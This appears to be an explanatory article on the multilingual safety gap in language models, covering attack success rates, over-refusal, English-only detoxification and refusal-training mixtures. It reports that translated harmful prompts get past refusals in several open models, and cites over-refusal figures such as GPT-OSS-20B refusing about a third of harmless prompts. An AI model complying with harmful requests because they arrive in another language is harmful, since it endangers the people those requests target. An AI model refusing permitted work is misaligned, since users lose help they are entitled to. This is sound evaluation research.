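# How Much Non-English Safety Data Closes the Multilingual Safety Gap

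## The safety gap between languages and how it is measured

Developers usually train large language models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for bomb-making instructions or help with fraud. Most of this training is in English, and a model that refuses a request in English sometimes complies when a user translates it into Albanian or Bengali. Researchers call this difference the multilingual safety gap.

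The obvious remedy is to train on safety examples in more languages. It is much less clear how many examples each language needs and how much examples in one language protect speakers of others. The second question matters to any developer who cannot pay for data in a hundred languages. The answers depend on how the gap is measured. For at least one current model, whether tests show any gap depends on the choice of prompts.

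### What safety training does

Developers first pre-train a model on a very large body of text, from which it learns languages. Safety training comes afterwards and uses far less data. Each safety example pairs a harmful prompt with either the answer the model should learn to give, normally a refusal, or two answers, one better than the other.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the model learns to reproduce the given answer. Write *x* for the prompt, *y* for the answer, *y<sub>t</sub>* for its successive tokens (words or pieces of words) and π<sub>θ</sub> for the probabilities that the model assigns. Training lowers the loss

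$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

which is small when the model gives every token of the refusal a high probability. The loss has no term for a bad answer, so a harmful reply becomes less likely only because the refusal becomes more likely. SFT also teaches wording along with behaviour. A Swahili example shows the model that it should refuse and how a refusal reads in Swahili, while an English example leaves the Swahili wording to whatever the model learned in pre-training.

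Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains on pairs: a preferred answer *y*⁺ and a dispreferred answer *y*⁻ to the same prompt. Its loss for one pair is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right).$$

Here π<sub>ref</sub> is a frozen copy of the model from before DPO, σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly training holds the model near the frozen copy. At the first step the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the other one. It depends only on the difference between the two logarithms, so it can fall even while both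 answers become less likely. For a harmful prompt the preferred answer is a refusal. For a harmless prompt a developer can make the refusal the dispreferred answer, which directly discourages needless refusals. Every example needs a good and a bad answer in the language concerned. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, take both from the model itself. They sample several answers to a harmful prompt and form a pair when the samples include both a refusal and an unsafe completion.

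### Why most of the data is English

*Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska et al., 2026) cites an earlier survey in which 78.5% of safety datasets were in English only. Its own review of 43 papers on safety beyond English found datasets in 111 languages. Chinese appears in 22 datasets, French in 19 and Italian in 18, while some languages, such as Burmese, appear in only one. About 85% of the datasets include an Indo-European language, and fewer than 11% include a Turkic, Dravidian or Uralic one. Many of the datasets are machine translations of English benchmarks.

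The safety gap exists partly because the usual alignment methods were developed around large annotated datasets and human feedback. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) points out that such datasets do not exist for most of the world's languages. Neuwinger and colleagues note that recruiting native speakers for such sensitive work is slow and expensive, and that human red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful answers) rarely reaches low-resource languages at scale. Machine translation is cheaper but does not supply local context, such as the name of a regional extremist movement. Generating the data with another language model is also difficult, because a well-aligned model often refuses to translate or write the harmful prompts that the dataset needs.

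Developers therefore have good reason to hope for zero-shot transfer, an improvement in a language for which the training run contained no safety examples.

### Attack success rate, gap and share closed

The basic quantity is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful prompts that a model answers with unsafe compliance. With *N* harmful prompts in language *l*,

$$\text{ASR}_l = \frac{\text{number of unsafe answers in language } l}{N}.$$

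The multilingual safety gap compares this rate with the English rate on matched prompts, that is, on the same requests in translation:

$$G_l = \text{ASR}_l - \text{ASR}_{\text{en}}.$$

Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, report the same difference for their benchmark of 18 languages. To judge a training run one can then compute the share of the gap closed,

$$C_l = 1 - \frac{G_l^{\text{after}}}{G_l^{\text{before}}},$$

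which is 100% when the gap vanishes, zero when training leaves it as it was, and negative when it grows.

These measures can come apart, as some invented numbers show.

| Invented case | English ASR, before → after | Other language's ASR, before → after | Gap in points, before → after | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both languages improve, English more | 20% → 2% | 40% → 30% | 20 → 28 | −40% |
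| English gets worse | 5% → 15% | 25% → 25% | 20 → 10 | 50% |
| Hardly any gap at the start | 5% → 2% | 6% → 4% | 1 → 2 | −100% |
| Negative gap at the start | 12% → 12% | 4% → 12% | −8 → 0 | 100% |

In the top row, the model becomes safer for all users, but the gap widens because English improves most. In the next row, English safety deteriorates, which closes half the gap without making any user safer. When the initial gap is one point, a few answers can greatly change the share closed, since one point in a test of 200 prompts is two answers. When the initial gap is negative, the formula no longer works, because a training run that tripled the other language's failures gets a perfect score. The share is informative only when the initial gap is large and positive, and even then it should be reported with the ASR of both languages.

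For zero-shot transfer to close the gap, English-only training must lower the failure rate in the untrained language by as much as it lowers the English rate, plus the whole initial gap. Suppose that this training cuts a model's failure rate in English from 10% to 2%, and that the Swahili rate starts at 30%. If the Swahili rate falls by the same 8 points, it reaches 22% and the gap stays at 20 points. If it falls by the same proportion, four fifths, it reaches 6% and the gap shrinks by 80%, to 4 points. Closing the gap completely would require a 28-point fall in Swahili. A held-out language (one that developers keep out of the safety data and use only for testing) can therefore improve clearly while the gap stays the same.

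### Where the measurement goes wrong

In languages a model handles badly, it sometimes produces repetition loops, echoes the prompt or returns nothing. A judge that looks only for harmful content scores these answers as safe because they contain none. If 12 of 100 answers are unsafe, 48 are refusals and 40 are garbled, the ASR is 12% with the garbled answers included and 20% without them. Dropping them can also bias the result, because the remaining prompts are not a random sample.

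Neuwinger and colleagues removed garbled answers from only one of the two prompt sets in their October 2026 evaluation of open models. The sets, both drawn from English collections, are 200 direct harmful requests from HarmBench and 500 held-out prompts from WildGuardMix, nearly all of which disguise the request as role play or something similar. Filtering the WildGuardMix results left about 85% of the answers from the two older models in the Swiss Apertus family. The larger of the two gets stuck repeating itself on most Amharic prompts, so its Amharic rate is based on the few, unusual answers that remained. The HarmBench tests were run before the filter was added, so those results include every answer, garbled or not.

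The definition of a successful attack matters at least as much. Ifebi and colleagues discard answers that are in the wrong language, shorter than 20 characters or full of invalid characters, then count every remaining answer that is not a refusal as a successful attack. By that rule, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, fails on 100% of harmful prompts in Yoruba and 97% in Zulu. Neuwinger and colleagues count only unsafe answers, and report an average of 15.9% across 60 languages for the same model. The prompts and languages also differ, but the scoring rule probably explains much of the difference, because the first rule counts a fluent Yoruba answer as a successful attack even if it misses the point of the question and is harmless.

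Labeling errors can also distort the measured gap. Researchers usually have too many answers in too many languages for people to read, so they use another language model as a judge, and these judges also work best in English. Suppose that a model gives unsafe answers to 20% of prompts in both English and Yoruba, and that the judge detects 90% of the unsafe answers in English but only 60% in Yoruba. The measured rates would be 18% and 12%, a gap of −6 points when the true gap is zero. To avoid this problem, Ifebi and colleagues translate answers back into English before judging them, but a poor translation can also cause errors by making a dangerous instruction unclear.

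Judges also differ in what they count as harmful. Neuwinger and colleagues had two judges from another model family re-label 5,000 answers and measured their agreement with the main judge by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement on attack success was only moderate, at 0.40 and 0.46, mainly because the main judge also counts partial compliance and information with both harmful and legitimate uses as successful attacks. The judges agreed more on whether a gap existed than on its size. Llama-3.3-70B found a gap between translated and English prompts in all three cases where the main judge had found one, but its estimates ranged from 3.5 to 10.5 points, compared with 4.1 to 5.7 for the main judge. Llama Guard, a dedicated safety classifier, confirmed the gap in two of the three cases, and its estimate for the third was too noisy to be conclusive.

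Finally, a model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero in every language and therefore no gap, so every ASR figure should be accompanied by a measure of over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Neuwinger and colleagues measure over-refusal by replacing the dangerous terms in their harmful prompts with innocuous ones. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, complies with almost no harmful prompts in any language, but it also refuses 32% of the harmless versions on HarmBench and 45% on WildGuardMix. These figures may be somewhat too high, because human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked.

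Over-refusal can also differ between languages within one model. On the HarmBench prompts, Llama-3.3-70B complies with 0.4% of harmful requests in Dutch, compared with 8.0% for English prompts built in the same way. It also refuses 27.8% of harmless requests in Dutch, compared with 0.7% in English. In Yoruba, it complies with 16.0% of harmful requests and refuses 0.3% of harmless ones. The model's threshold for refusing any request seems to differ between languages, and judging by ASR alone would make Dutch look like a success of safety training.

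### From XSafety to the open models of 2026

*All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023) introduced XSafety, an early systematic benchmark with 2,800 prompts in each of ten widely spoken languages. Professional translators corrected the machine translations in two rounds. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, gave unsafe answers to 1.0% of the English prompts and to an average of 15.9% in the other nine languages, with 37.4% in Bengali. Vicuna, an open model, gave unsafe answers to 6.0% of the prompts in English and 81.6% in Bengali. ChatGPT also judged the answers, reading them in English translation, and annotators agreed with it in 88.5% of 1,400 sampled cases. The models are long out of date, but every one tested had a higher average rate of unsafe answers outside English, and this pattern shaped later research.

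That is no longer true of every model. For the 2026 evaluation, Neuwinger and colleagues replaced the dangerous phrases in each English prompt with blanks, translated the remaining text and two paraphrases of it, and then filled in the blanks in the target language. This produced up to 15 variants of each prompt per language. The HarmBench set covers 60 languages and the WildGuardMix set covers 44. All figures below are percentages, and lower is better.

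| Model | HarmBench, English originals | HarmBench, translated | WildGuardMix, English originals | WildGuardMix, translated | Harmless twins refused (HarmBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 3.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 31.8 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 0.0 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 2.8 | 25.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5 | 4.2 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 6.7 | 5.6 | 7.7 |
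| Apertus-8B | 8.5 | 10.1 | 4.3 | 10.5 | 10.2 |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5 | 13.0 | 3.2 | 14.2 | 5.3 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0 | 13.7 | 2.8 | 10.7 | 4.6 |

Olmo, from the Allen Institute for AI, is the clearest case. It refused all 200 English originals but complied with 13.7% of the translated variants (95% confidence interval 12.2 to 15.2). Rewording cannot explain the jump, because English prompts put through the same process of blanks and paraphrases succeeded only 0.2% of the time. Size does not explain the ranking either, since Apertus-70B has one of the widest gaps while the smaller Qwen3.5-27B, from Alibaba, stays below 1% on both sets. On HarmBench, Qwen does so without refusing many harmless requests. A large gap on translated prompts of this kind is evidently avoidable, at least for a model of Qwen's size.

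Llama-3.3-70B fails more often in English than in translation, so its gap is negative, but the size of the gap depends on the English baseline. The gap is −7.7 points against HarmBench's original English prompts and −2.7 against English prompts that went through the same template process. On WildGuardMix, the same change of baseline makes the gap more negative, from −1.1 to −6.3. Google's Gemma has a negative gap on HarmBench and a positive one on WildGuardMix. In all these comparisons, the English failure rates are less certain than the translated ones because they are based on few prompts. Llama's English rate of 13.0%, for example, has an interval of 8.5 to 18.0.

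The averages hide large differences between languages. Apertus-v1.5-8B looks nearly as safe as Qwen at 1.9%, yet it complies with 15.5% of harmful prompts in Yoruba, 11.1% in Hausa and 9.0% in Zulu, against 0.1% in German and Chinese. A developer adding safety data to that model could start with Yoruba, Hausa and Zulu. It is harder to choose languages for Olmo. Its rate is 2.4% in French but 25.8% in Albanian, 25.1% in Bengali and 24.4% in Greek, all well above the 15.2% in Zulu, so scarcity of text cannot be the whole explanation. Olmo also refuses 11.3% of the harmless twins in French but only 1.3% in Greek. Some of its gap may therefore exist because it refuses fewer requests of any kind outside a few large languages. Data that simply raised refusal everywhere would lower the ASR in those languages, but Olmo would also refuse more harmless requests.

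The ASR of 13.7% is per attempt, and an attacker can try again. Each HarmBench request has roughly 870 variants across languages, wordings and fillings. Olmo gave an unsafe answer to at least one variant of each of the 200 requests it refused in the original English.

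## English-only training against toxic text, tested in 17 languages

The easiest remedy for a gap like Olmo's would be English safety data whose effect carries over to every other language. The strongest evidence that this can happen comes from *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (Li, Yong and Bach, 2024), which used only English examples to train six models to avoid toxic text, including insults, threats, slurs and sexually explicit language. Afterwards, all six produced much less toxic text across 17 languages.

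### The experiment

The training data were 24,576 English preference pairs built for an earlier study, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024). Each prompt is a Wikipedia passage with two synthetic continuations, a clean one marked as preferred and a toxic one marked as dispreferred. The prompts are encyclopedia text, so they contain no requests that a model could refuse.

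Li and colleagues chose models that differ widely in the languages they were trained on. mGPT and the two sizes of BLOOM are multilingual, Aya-23 was designed to cover 23 languages, and Llama 2 and Llama 3 were trained mostly on English text. Aya-23 had already been trained to follow instructions, although the paper calls all of these models base models, meaning models that have only been through pre-training.

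The test prompts came from RTP-LX, a set of about 1,000 prompts per language meant to provoke toxic continuations. Professional translators translated some from English, and native writers added others that target a particular culture. For each prompt, the model wrote 25 continuations of 20 tokens each. Perspective API, an automatic toxicity scorer, rated every continuation from 0 to 1, and those scoring above 0.5 counted as toxic. The main measure is the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation. The table gives averages over the 17 languages.

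| Model | Parameters trained | Prompts with a toxic continuation, before → after | Perplexity, before → after | Distinct two-word sequences, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | All | 46.8% → 3.9% | 18.7 → 23.7 | 0.825 → 0.807 |
| BLOOM 1.7B | All | 45.6% → 6.3% | 18.6 → 25.4 | 0.816 → 0.819 |
| BLOOM 7.1B | Adapters | 49.2% → 14.5% | 19.1 → 21.6 | 0.810 → 0.812 |
| Llama 2 7B | Adapters | 55.5% → 21.4% | 14.3 → 17.0 | 0.801 → 0.756 |
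| Llama 3 8B | Adapters | 64.2% → 20.1% | 16.3 → 19.9 | 0.803 → 0.743 |
| Aya-23 8B | Adapters | 56.8% → 23.2% | 15.8 → 18.3 | 0.781 → 0.660 |

The toxicity figures are not comparable with an attack success rate, because one bad continuation in 25 is enough to count against the model. If every continuation had the same chance *p* of being toxic, the chance of at least one in 25 would be

$$1 - (1 - p)^{25}.$$

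On that simplified assumption, mGPT's 46.8% corresponds to about 2.5% of single continuations, and its 3.9% to about 0.16%.

An average over 17 languages does not show directly whether the other languages caught up with English. mGPT's overall toxicity rate is 3.9%, so the other languages cannot exceed English by much more than 4 points on average. Llama 3 still produced a toxic continuation for a fifth of the prompts, so its rates could differ widely between languages. In mGPT, toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean and Czech. The model's internal representations of these three languages also match its English ones less closely than those of most other languages in the test.

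### Adapters and model size

The two models that improved most are the two smallest, and the only two in which Li and colleagues trained every parameter. For the larger models they used QLoRA, which needs fewer computing resources because it freezes the original model and trains small added matrices called adapters. Here the adapters came to less than 2% of the trainable parameters. We therefore can't tell from the table alone whether larger models are harder to detoxify or whether these models were trained with a weaker method.

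To separate the two explanations, Li and colleagues trained BLOOM-1.7B both with adapters and in full, for the same number of steps. The version with adapters remained more toxic, so the training method accounts for at least some of the difference. The method may account for less than this comparison suggests, because the BLOOM runs stopped at five passes through the data, while the 7B and 8B models could train for up to 20. They did not train any of the larger models in full, so model size may also matter.

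### What the models lost

Perplexity measures how improbable a continuation is under another language model, here mT5-XL, given the prompt. Lower values indicate more fluent text. Perplexity rose in every model, by 13% (BLOOM-7.1B) to 37% (BLOOM-1.7B). Higher learning rates reduced toxicity further but also increased perplexity more.

Li and colleagues offer a fairly harmless explanation. About 40% of the RTP-LX prompts already contain toxic words, and the most natural continuation of an insult is another insult. A clean continuation doesn't fit the context, so mT5-XL assigns it a lower probability even if it is well formed.

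The loss of variety is harder to explain this way. The share of distinct two-word sequences fell sharply in Aya-23 and noticeably in both Llama models, but barely changed in BLOOM. Earlier work on English found that preference training pushes models toward one style of writing, and the same seems to have happened here in other languages.

The training apparently did not reduce general ability. On three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning in Vietnamese, Russian, Hindi and Chinese, no score fell by more than 0.1 points. However, these tests were run only on BLOOM-7.1B, one of the models that lost no variety.

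### Why English training could affect other languages

The proposed explanation concerns the feed-forward blocks, which make up a large part of each layer in a language model. As the model reads a text, it keeps a vector *x* for each token and updates it layer by layer. A feed-forward block contributes a sum over many neurons:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_j a_j v_j, \qquad a_j = \phi(k_j \cdot x).$$

Each neuron *j* has a key vector *k<sub>j</sub>*, which detects a pattern in *x*, and a value vector *v<sub>j</sub>*. When *x* points in a similar direction to *k<sub>j</sub>*, the product *k<sub>j</sub>* · *x* is large, and the function φ turns it into a large activation *a<sub>j</sub>*. The activation determines how much of the value vector the block adds to *x*. After the last layer, the model converts *x* into a score for every token in its vocabulary, so a value vector that points toward a group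 of words makes those words more likely.

Lee and colleagues had argued that DPO reduces the activation of the neurons that lead to toxic words, but does not remove a model's ability to write toxic English. Li and colleagues studied mGPT to find out whether the same neurons also lead to toxic words in other languages.

Li and colleagues first trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that finds the direction in the model's internal vectors that best separates toxic from harmless English comments. It classified 94.3% of held-out comments correctly, which is only modestly better than approving every comment, since about 90% were harmless. They then compared the value vectors of all 196,608 neurons with this direction and kept the 100 closest. Of these, 36 were active on average while mGPT continued toxic English prompts.

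Many of the 36 value vectors promote related words in several languages. One raises the probability of words for sex and pornography in English, Spanish, Russian and other languages, and another does the same for words about propaganda and corruption. But the vectors are only loosely related to toxicity. Li and colleagues could not assign a toxic theme to at least 13 of the 36, and one vector they labeled as sexual content mostly promotes ordinary words for "woman" and "girl".

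The key vectors are multilingual too. Li and colleagues selected the neurons with English prompts, but toxic prompts in many other languages also activated them. This is possible because a multilingual model tends to represent sentences with the same meaning as similar vectors, whatever the language. A Spanish threat and its English translation therefore produce similar values of *x*, and both match the same key.

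Together these properties could explain how English training reduces toxicity in other languages. English DPO reduces a neuron's activation on toxic English prompts. A similar Spanish prompt activates the same neuron, which also promotes Spanish insults, so Spanish toxicity falls even though the training data contained no Spanish. Consistent with this explanation, the average activation of the 36 neurons fell in all 17 languages after English training.

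Li and colleagues also changed the activations by hand, without training. When they raised just four neurons associated with sexual words, mGPT completed the neutral opening "I want to" with obscene text in English, Chinese, French and Spanish. When they lowered all 36, average toxicity across the 17 languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032. These neurons can evidently control toxicity in many languages.

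In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested whether DPO works mainly by quieting these toxic neurons, using English prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B, Mistral-7B and GPT-2 Medium. They measured the neurons' activations after DPO and copied those values into the original model, leaving everything else unchanged. If DPO worked mainly this way, the copied values should have reproduced most of its effect. Copying the values for the 256 neurons closest to the toxic direction reproduced only 2.5% of the reduction in toxicity in Gemma and 24% in GPT-2, with the other two models in between.

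Most of the effect came from small shifts spread across the network. In each model, slightly more than half of the neurons moved away from the toxic direction during DPO. When Yang and colleagues copied the new activations of these neurons, toxicity fell close to the DPO level in Llama and Gemma and below it in GPT-2 and Mistral.

The two sets of results are compatible because a neuron can have a strong effect when someone suppresses it and still contribute little to what training does. Li and colleagues could choose how strongly to suppress their 36 neurons, while Yang and colleagues used only the changes that DPO had actually made. Yang and colleagues also did not test mGPT or any language other than English, so they have not disproved the multilingual account. Small shifts throughout a network might also carry over between languages if the languages share a direction for toxicity. That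 would be a different explanation from a few dozen shared neurons, and it would need its own multilingual test.

### Tests on other models

Later in 2024, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández published the closest reproduction, *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*. They used the same English pairs and test prompts on four instruction-tuned models, training each through adapters for one pass over the data. They scored the most toxic of 25 continuations for each prompt, then averaged the scores over prompts and non-English languages. They also trained each model by SFT on the clean continuations alone, which shows what the toxic half of each pair contributes.

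| Model | Before training | After DPO on the pairs | After SFT on the clean halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 23 8B | 0.541 | 0.318 | 0.576 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 0.472 | 0.284 | 0.534 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.539 | 0.341 | 0.566 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.495 | 0.442 | 0.571 |

The Aya 23 result agrees well with the original experiment, in which the same measure fell from 0.559 to 0.303. Aya Expanse and Llama 3.1 also improved by more than a third. Gemma 2 improved by only about 11%, or less if measured from the starting value of 0.481 that appears elsewhere in the paper. English-only DPO therefore lowered toxicity in other languages every time, but the size of the effect depended heavily on the model.

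SFT on the clean halves made all four models more toxic. It used the same English text, so the benefit must depend on training the model away from the toxic continuation, which SFT does not do. Neplenbroek and colleagues also saw toxicity increase after SFT on about 95,000 non-toxic comments from news sites, so more clean text did not solve the problem.

An experiment with far less data also found no benefit from English SFT in the Aya models. Beniwal, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking mBad! Supervised Fine-tuning for Cross-Lingual Detoxification*, trained Aya Expanse and Aya 23 on 300 neutral English sentences. Average toxicity across seven test languages rose from about 23 out of 100 by 2.0 points in Aya Expanse and 0.8 in Aya 23, changes small enough that they may be noise. The English score also got slightly worse in Aya Expanse, so there was no English improvement to carry over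 to other languages. SFT on 300 Spanish sentences, however, lowered the average by 10 to 11 points in the same two models.

Neplenbroek and colleagues found worse side effects than the original experiment had suggested. After English DPO, Llama 3.1 was more likely to continue a non-English prompt in another language. In one example, it answered a toxic German prompt with harmless English. Both Aya models kept to the language of the prompt but became less fluent in it. Neplenbroek and colleagues measured fluency on neutral sentences, such as one about an open door, so the drop cannot be explained by clean continuations sounding unnatural after toxic prompts. They advise developers to detoxify a model in the language its users speak, particularly when that language is rare in the pre-training data.

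These experiments support the 2024 result on a second set of models. None includes a model released after 2024, so they don't show whether newer models such as Qwen3.5 or Olmo 3.1 would respond the same way.

### Continuing toxic text and refusing a harmful request

Li and colleagues contrast their finding with earlier studies of malicious instructions, in which safety training carried over poorly to low-resource languages and even to Chinese. They do not present it as a solution to the multilingual safety gap. The detoxified models' behavior helps explain why the results differ.

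When prompted with a violent threat against gay people, mGPT originally continued with similar text, but after DPO it continued as a news story quoting the threat. Neplenbroek and colleagues noticed that larger models also often treat a toxic prompt as a quotation or a headline. This is a reasonable way to avoid toxic wording, but it isn't a refusal.

A request for bomb-making instructions and the answer to it can both be polite. Perspective API would give calm, accurate instructions a low toxicity score, so a model could have a toxicity rate near zero and an attack success rate near 100%. To refuse, a model has to recognize what the user wants and then decline, ideally in the user's language, and the English pairs contain no examples of either step.

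The proposed mechanism also fits toxic text better than refusal. Toxicity depends largely on individual words, and training can easily reduce obscene words in ten languages if one neuron promotes them in all ten. Whether a chemical procedure is dangerous depends on the meaning of the whole answer, and most of the words in that answer also appear in harmless chemistry. Refusal could still carry over between languages through some other mechanism, but the toxicity result is only weak evidence that it does, so English-only refusal training has to be tested directly.

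The choice of languages also limits the result. Perspective API mainly supports languages with plenty of available text, so the 17 do not include Yoruba, Hausa, Zulu, Bengali or Albanian, where some open models from 2026 fail most often. Li and colleagues warn that their method may leave speakers of low-resource languages exposed.

Every model received the same 24,576 English pairs. No run replaced some of them with pairs in Hindi or Korean, the languages that improved least in mGPT, so the experiments don't show how much a few hundred pairs in another language would have added. For a developer deciding what data to buy, this is the largest omission. Neplenbroek and colleagues saved ten checkpoints while training Llama 3.1, and its behavior kept changing gradually until the end of the run, so the amount of English data probably matters.

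## Four mixtures of refusal data in twelve European languages

A direct test of English-only refusal training needs harmful requests paired with refusals, and comparison models trained on the same kind of data in more languages. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) ran such a test in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*. They built RefusEU, a dataset of refusals in twelve European languages, and trained a small and a large Llama model on four mixtures of it, one of them English only.

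In the large model, English data removed most of the unsafe answers in the other languages, and data in all twelve languages removed nearly all of the rest. In the small model, English data alone did better than data in all twelve languages, which contradicts the paper's text.

### Building the dataset

A language model wrote RefusEU's harmful questions directly in each language rather than translating them from English. Krasnodębska and colleagues translated only the model's instructions, which they had developed in Polish for an earlier study. For each question, the instructions specified one of 14 categories of harm (such as violent crime or election fraud), a specific activity within that category, and one of ten styles (such as role play, youth slang or a false claim of authority).

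In a trial of two generators, Llama-3.1-70B produced unsafe questions 74% of the time in English, 39% in Polish and 21% in Slovenian. Mistral-Small-24B did so 98%, 97% and 71% of the time. Krasnodębska and colleagues then generated more than 100,000 questions per language. They kept a question only if two safety classifiers, Llama Guard and PolyGuard, both labeled it unsafe and a language detector confirmed it was in the right language.

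DPO requires a preferred and a dispreferred answer to each question. Llama-3.1-70B wrote the preferred answers, with instructions to refuse, explain why the request was harmful and stay in the user's language. A copy of the same model with its refusals removed wrote the dispreferred answers. A pair stayed in the dataset if both classifiers labeled the preferred answer safe and at least one labeled the dispreferred answer unsafe. This left more than 4,000 pairs per language.

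A researcher read 100 pairs per language in machine translation. All 1,200 preferred answers were safe refusals, but the dispreferred answers were not always dangerous. The researcher judged 96 of the 100 dangerous in Polish, 63 each in French and Latvian, and 57 in German. In one German example, the supposedly harmful reply thanks the user and says that such matters need careful handling. DPO on a pair like that teaches the model to prefer a refusal to a vague but harmless reply, so the same number of pairs doesn't teach quite the same preference in every language.

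The test set has 1,400 prompts per language, 100 for each category of harm. The training set has 2,889 pairs per language, spread much less evenly, with 350 pairs in each of five categories but only 35 about suicide and self-harm. Krasnodębska and colleagues put each combination of category and style entirely into one set or the other in all languages, so a model can't train on the Czech version of a question that appears in the Slovak test. Both sets still come from the same generator and instructions, so the test measures how well a model learned to refuse this kind of question and is weaker evidence of how it handles prompts from other sources.

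### The four mixtures

Every mixture contains 2,889 pairs for each language it includes.

| Mixture | Languages | Training pairs |
|---|---|---|
| English only | English | 2,889 |
| High-resource only | English, German, Italian, French, Spanish, Portuguese | 17,334 |
| All but English | The other eleven | 31,779 |
| Balanced | All twelve | 34,668 |

The six languages outside the high-resource mixture are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian. Krasnodębska and colleagues call them low-resource, but all six are national languages of EU countries, and Polish in particular has far more text available than Yoruba or Hausa.

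Training started from Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters that other developers had modified to remove refusals. Every run used DPO with the same settings and made three passes through its data. Over the three passes, the balanced runs processed about 104,000 examples and the English-only runs about 8,700.

Krasnodębska and colleagues scored the answers with the same two classifiers that had filtered the training data, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to settle disagreements between them. If both classifiers miss some kind of harm in Latvian, that error affects both the training pairs and the test scores.

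### The 70B model

The table gives attack success rates in percent. The high-resource average includes English.

| 70B model | English | High-resource average | Low-resource average | Slovenian | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 3.29 | 1.61 | 4.42 | 7.43 | 3.01 |
| Refusals removed | 81.14 | 67.17 | 68.69 | 73.29 | 67.93 |
| English only | 0.05 | 1.17 | 9.06 | 19.80 | 5.12 |
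| High-resource only | 0.43 | 0.59 | 5.18 | 11.14 | 2.89 |
| All but English | 2.36 | 1.17 | 2.86 | 4.17 | 2.01 |
| Balanced | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.77 | 1.47 | 0.47 |

Training on English alone lowered the low-resource average from 68.69% to 9.06%. The balanced mixture lowered it to 0.77%, so the English pairs achieved about 88% of that reduction with a twelfth of the data. This is strong zero-shot transfer in refusing harmful requests, a behavior the toxicity experiments could not test.

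The remaining failures were concentrated in a few languages. After English-only training, the model still answered 19.80% of the harmful Slovenian prompts and 13.54% of the Slovak ones, but only 2.12% of the Polish ones. In Slovenian, that is about 277 unsafe answers to 1,400 prompts, compared with about 21 after balanced training.

English-only training also reversed the gap between English and the low-resource languages. With its refusals removed, the starting model's compliance rate was about 12 points higher in English. After English-only training, the rate was 9 points higher in the low-resource languages, because the English rate fell almost to zero and the others did not. After balanced training, the gap was less than one point.

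Safety training also transferred from the other languages to English. The mixture without English lowered the English rate from 81.14% to 2.36%, slightly below the original Llama's rate.

One Polish result doesn't fit the pattern. The 70B model complied with 8.25% of Polish prompts after training on all languages but English, which included 2,889 Polish pairs, but with only 0.10% after training on the high-resource mixture, which included none. Krasnodębska and colleagues report no repeated runs, so the difference may be chance variation between training runs. Small differences between mixtures are therefore hard to interpret, but the drop from 9.06% to 0.77% is large and appears in all six low-resource languages.

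### The 8B model and a conflict in the paper

The results for the smaller model look quite different.

| 8B model | English | High-resource average | Low-resource average | Slovenian | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 0.60 | 2.02 | 18.49 | 33.65 | 10.25 |
| Refusals removed | 74.71 | 59.77 | 58.99 | 58.21 | 59.38 |
| English only | 0.94 | 1.76 | 3.29 | 2.09 | 2.52 |
| High-resource only | 0.57 | 2.56 | 3.85 | 3.07 | 3.20 |
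| All but English | 2.50 | 1.36 | 2.89 | 1.09 | 2.13 |
| Balanced | 1.21 | 1.06 | 5.98 | 1.82 | 3.52 |

In the paper's table, the balanced mixture has the lowest attack success rates of the four mixtures for the 70B model. For the 8B model, it has the highest average, at 3.52%, compared with 2.52% for English only, and has the lowest rate only in the high-resource languages. The paper's text differs from the table, reporting that the balanced mixture gave the lowest rates for both model sizes.

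The table is probably right, because its English-only figures appear again in the results of a separate set of single-language runs, where the text also describes English as the best training language. Results on a second benchmark, RTP-LX, also support the table. On this set of toxic prompts from the detoxification experiments, the 8B model's failure rate fell from 18.1% to 1.0% after English-only training and to 2.2% after balanced training. On a third benchmark, PolygloToxicityPrompts, the two mixtures tied at 3.0%.

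This is still not enough evidence to conclude that small models learn better from English alone. With 16,800 test prompts per mixture, a difference of one point is too large to come from the choice of prompts, but it could easily come from variation between training runs. Leaving English out of the balanced mixture lowered the 8B model's average from 3.52% to 2.13% and raised the 70B model's from 0.47% to 2.01%. There is no obvious reason why the same 2,889 English refusals should harm one model and help the other. If two runs on similar data can differ by 1.5 points, the four mixtures can't be ranked for the 8B model.

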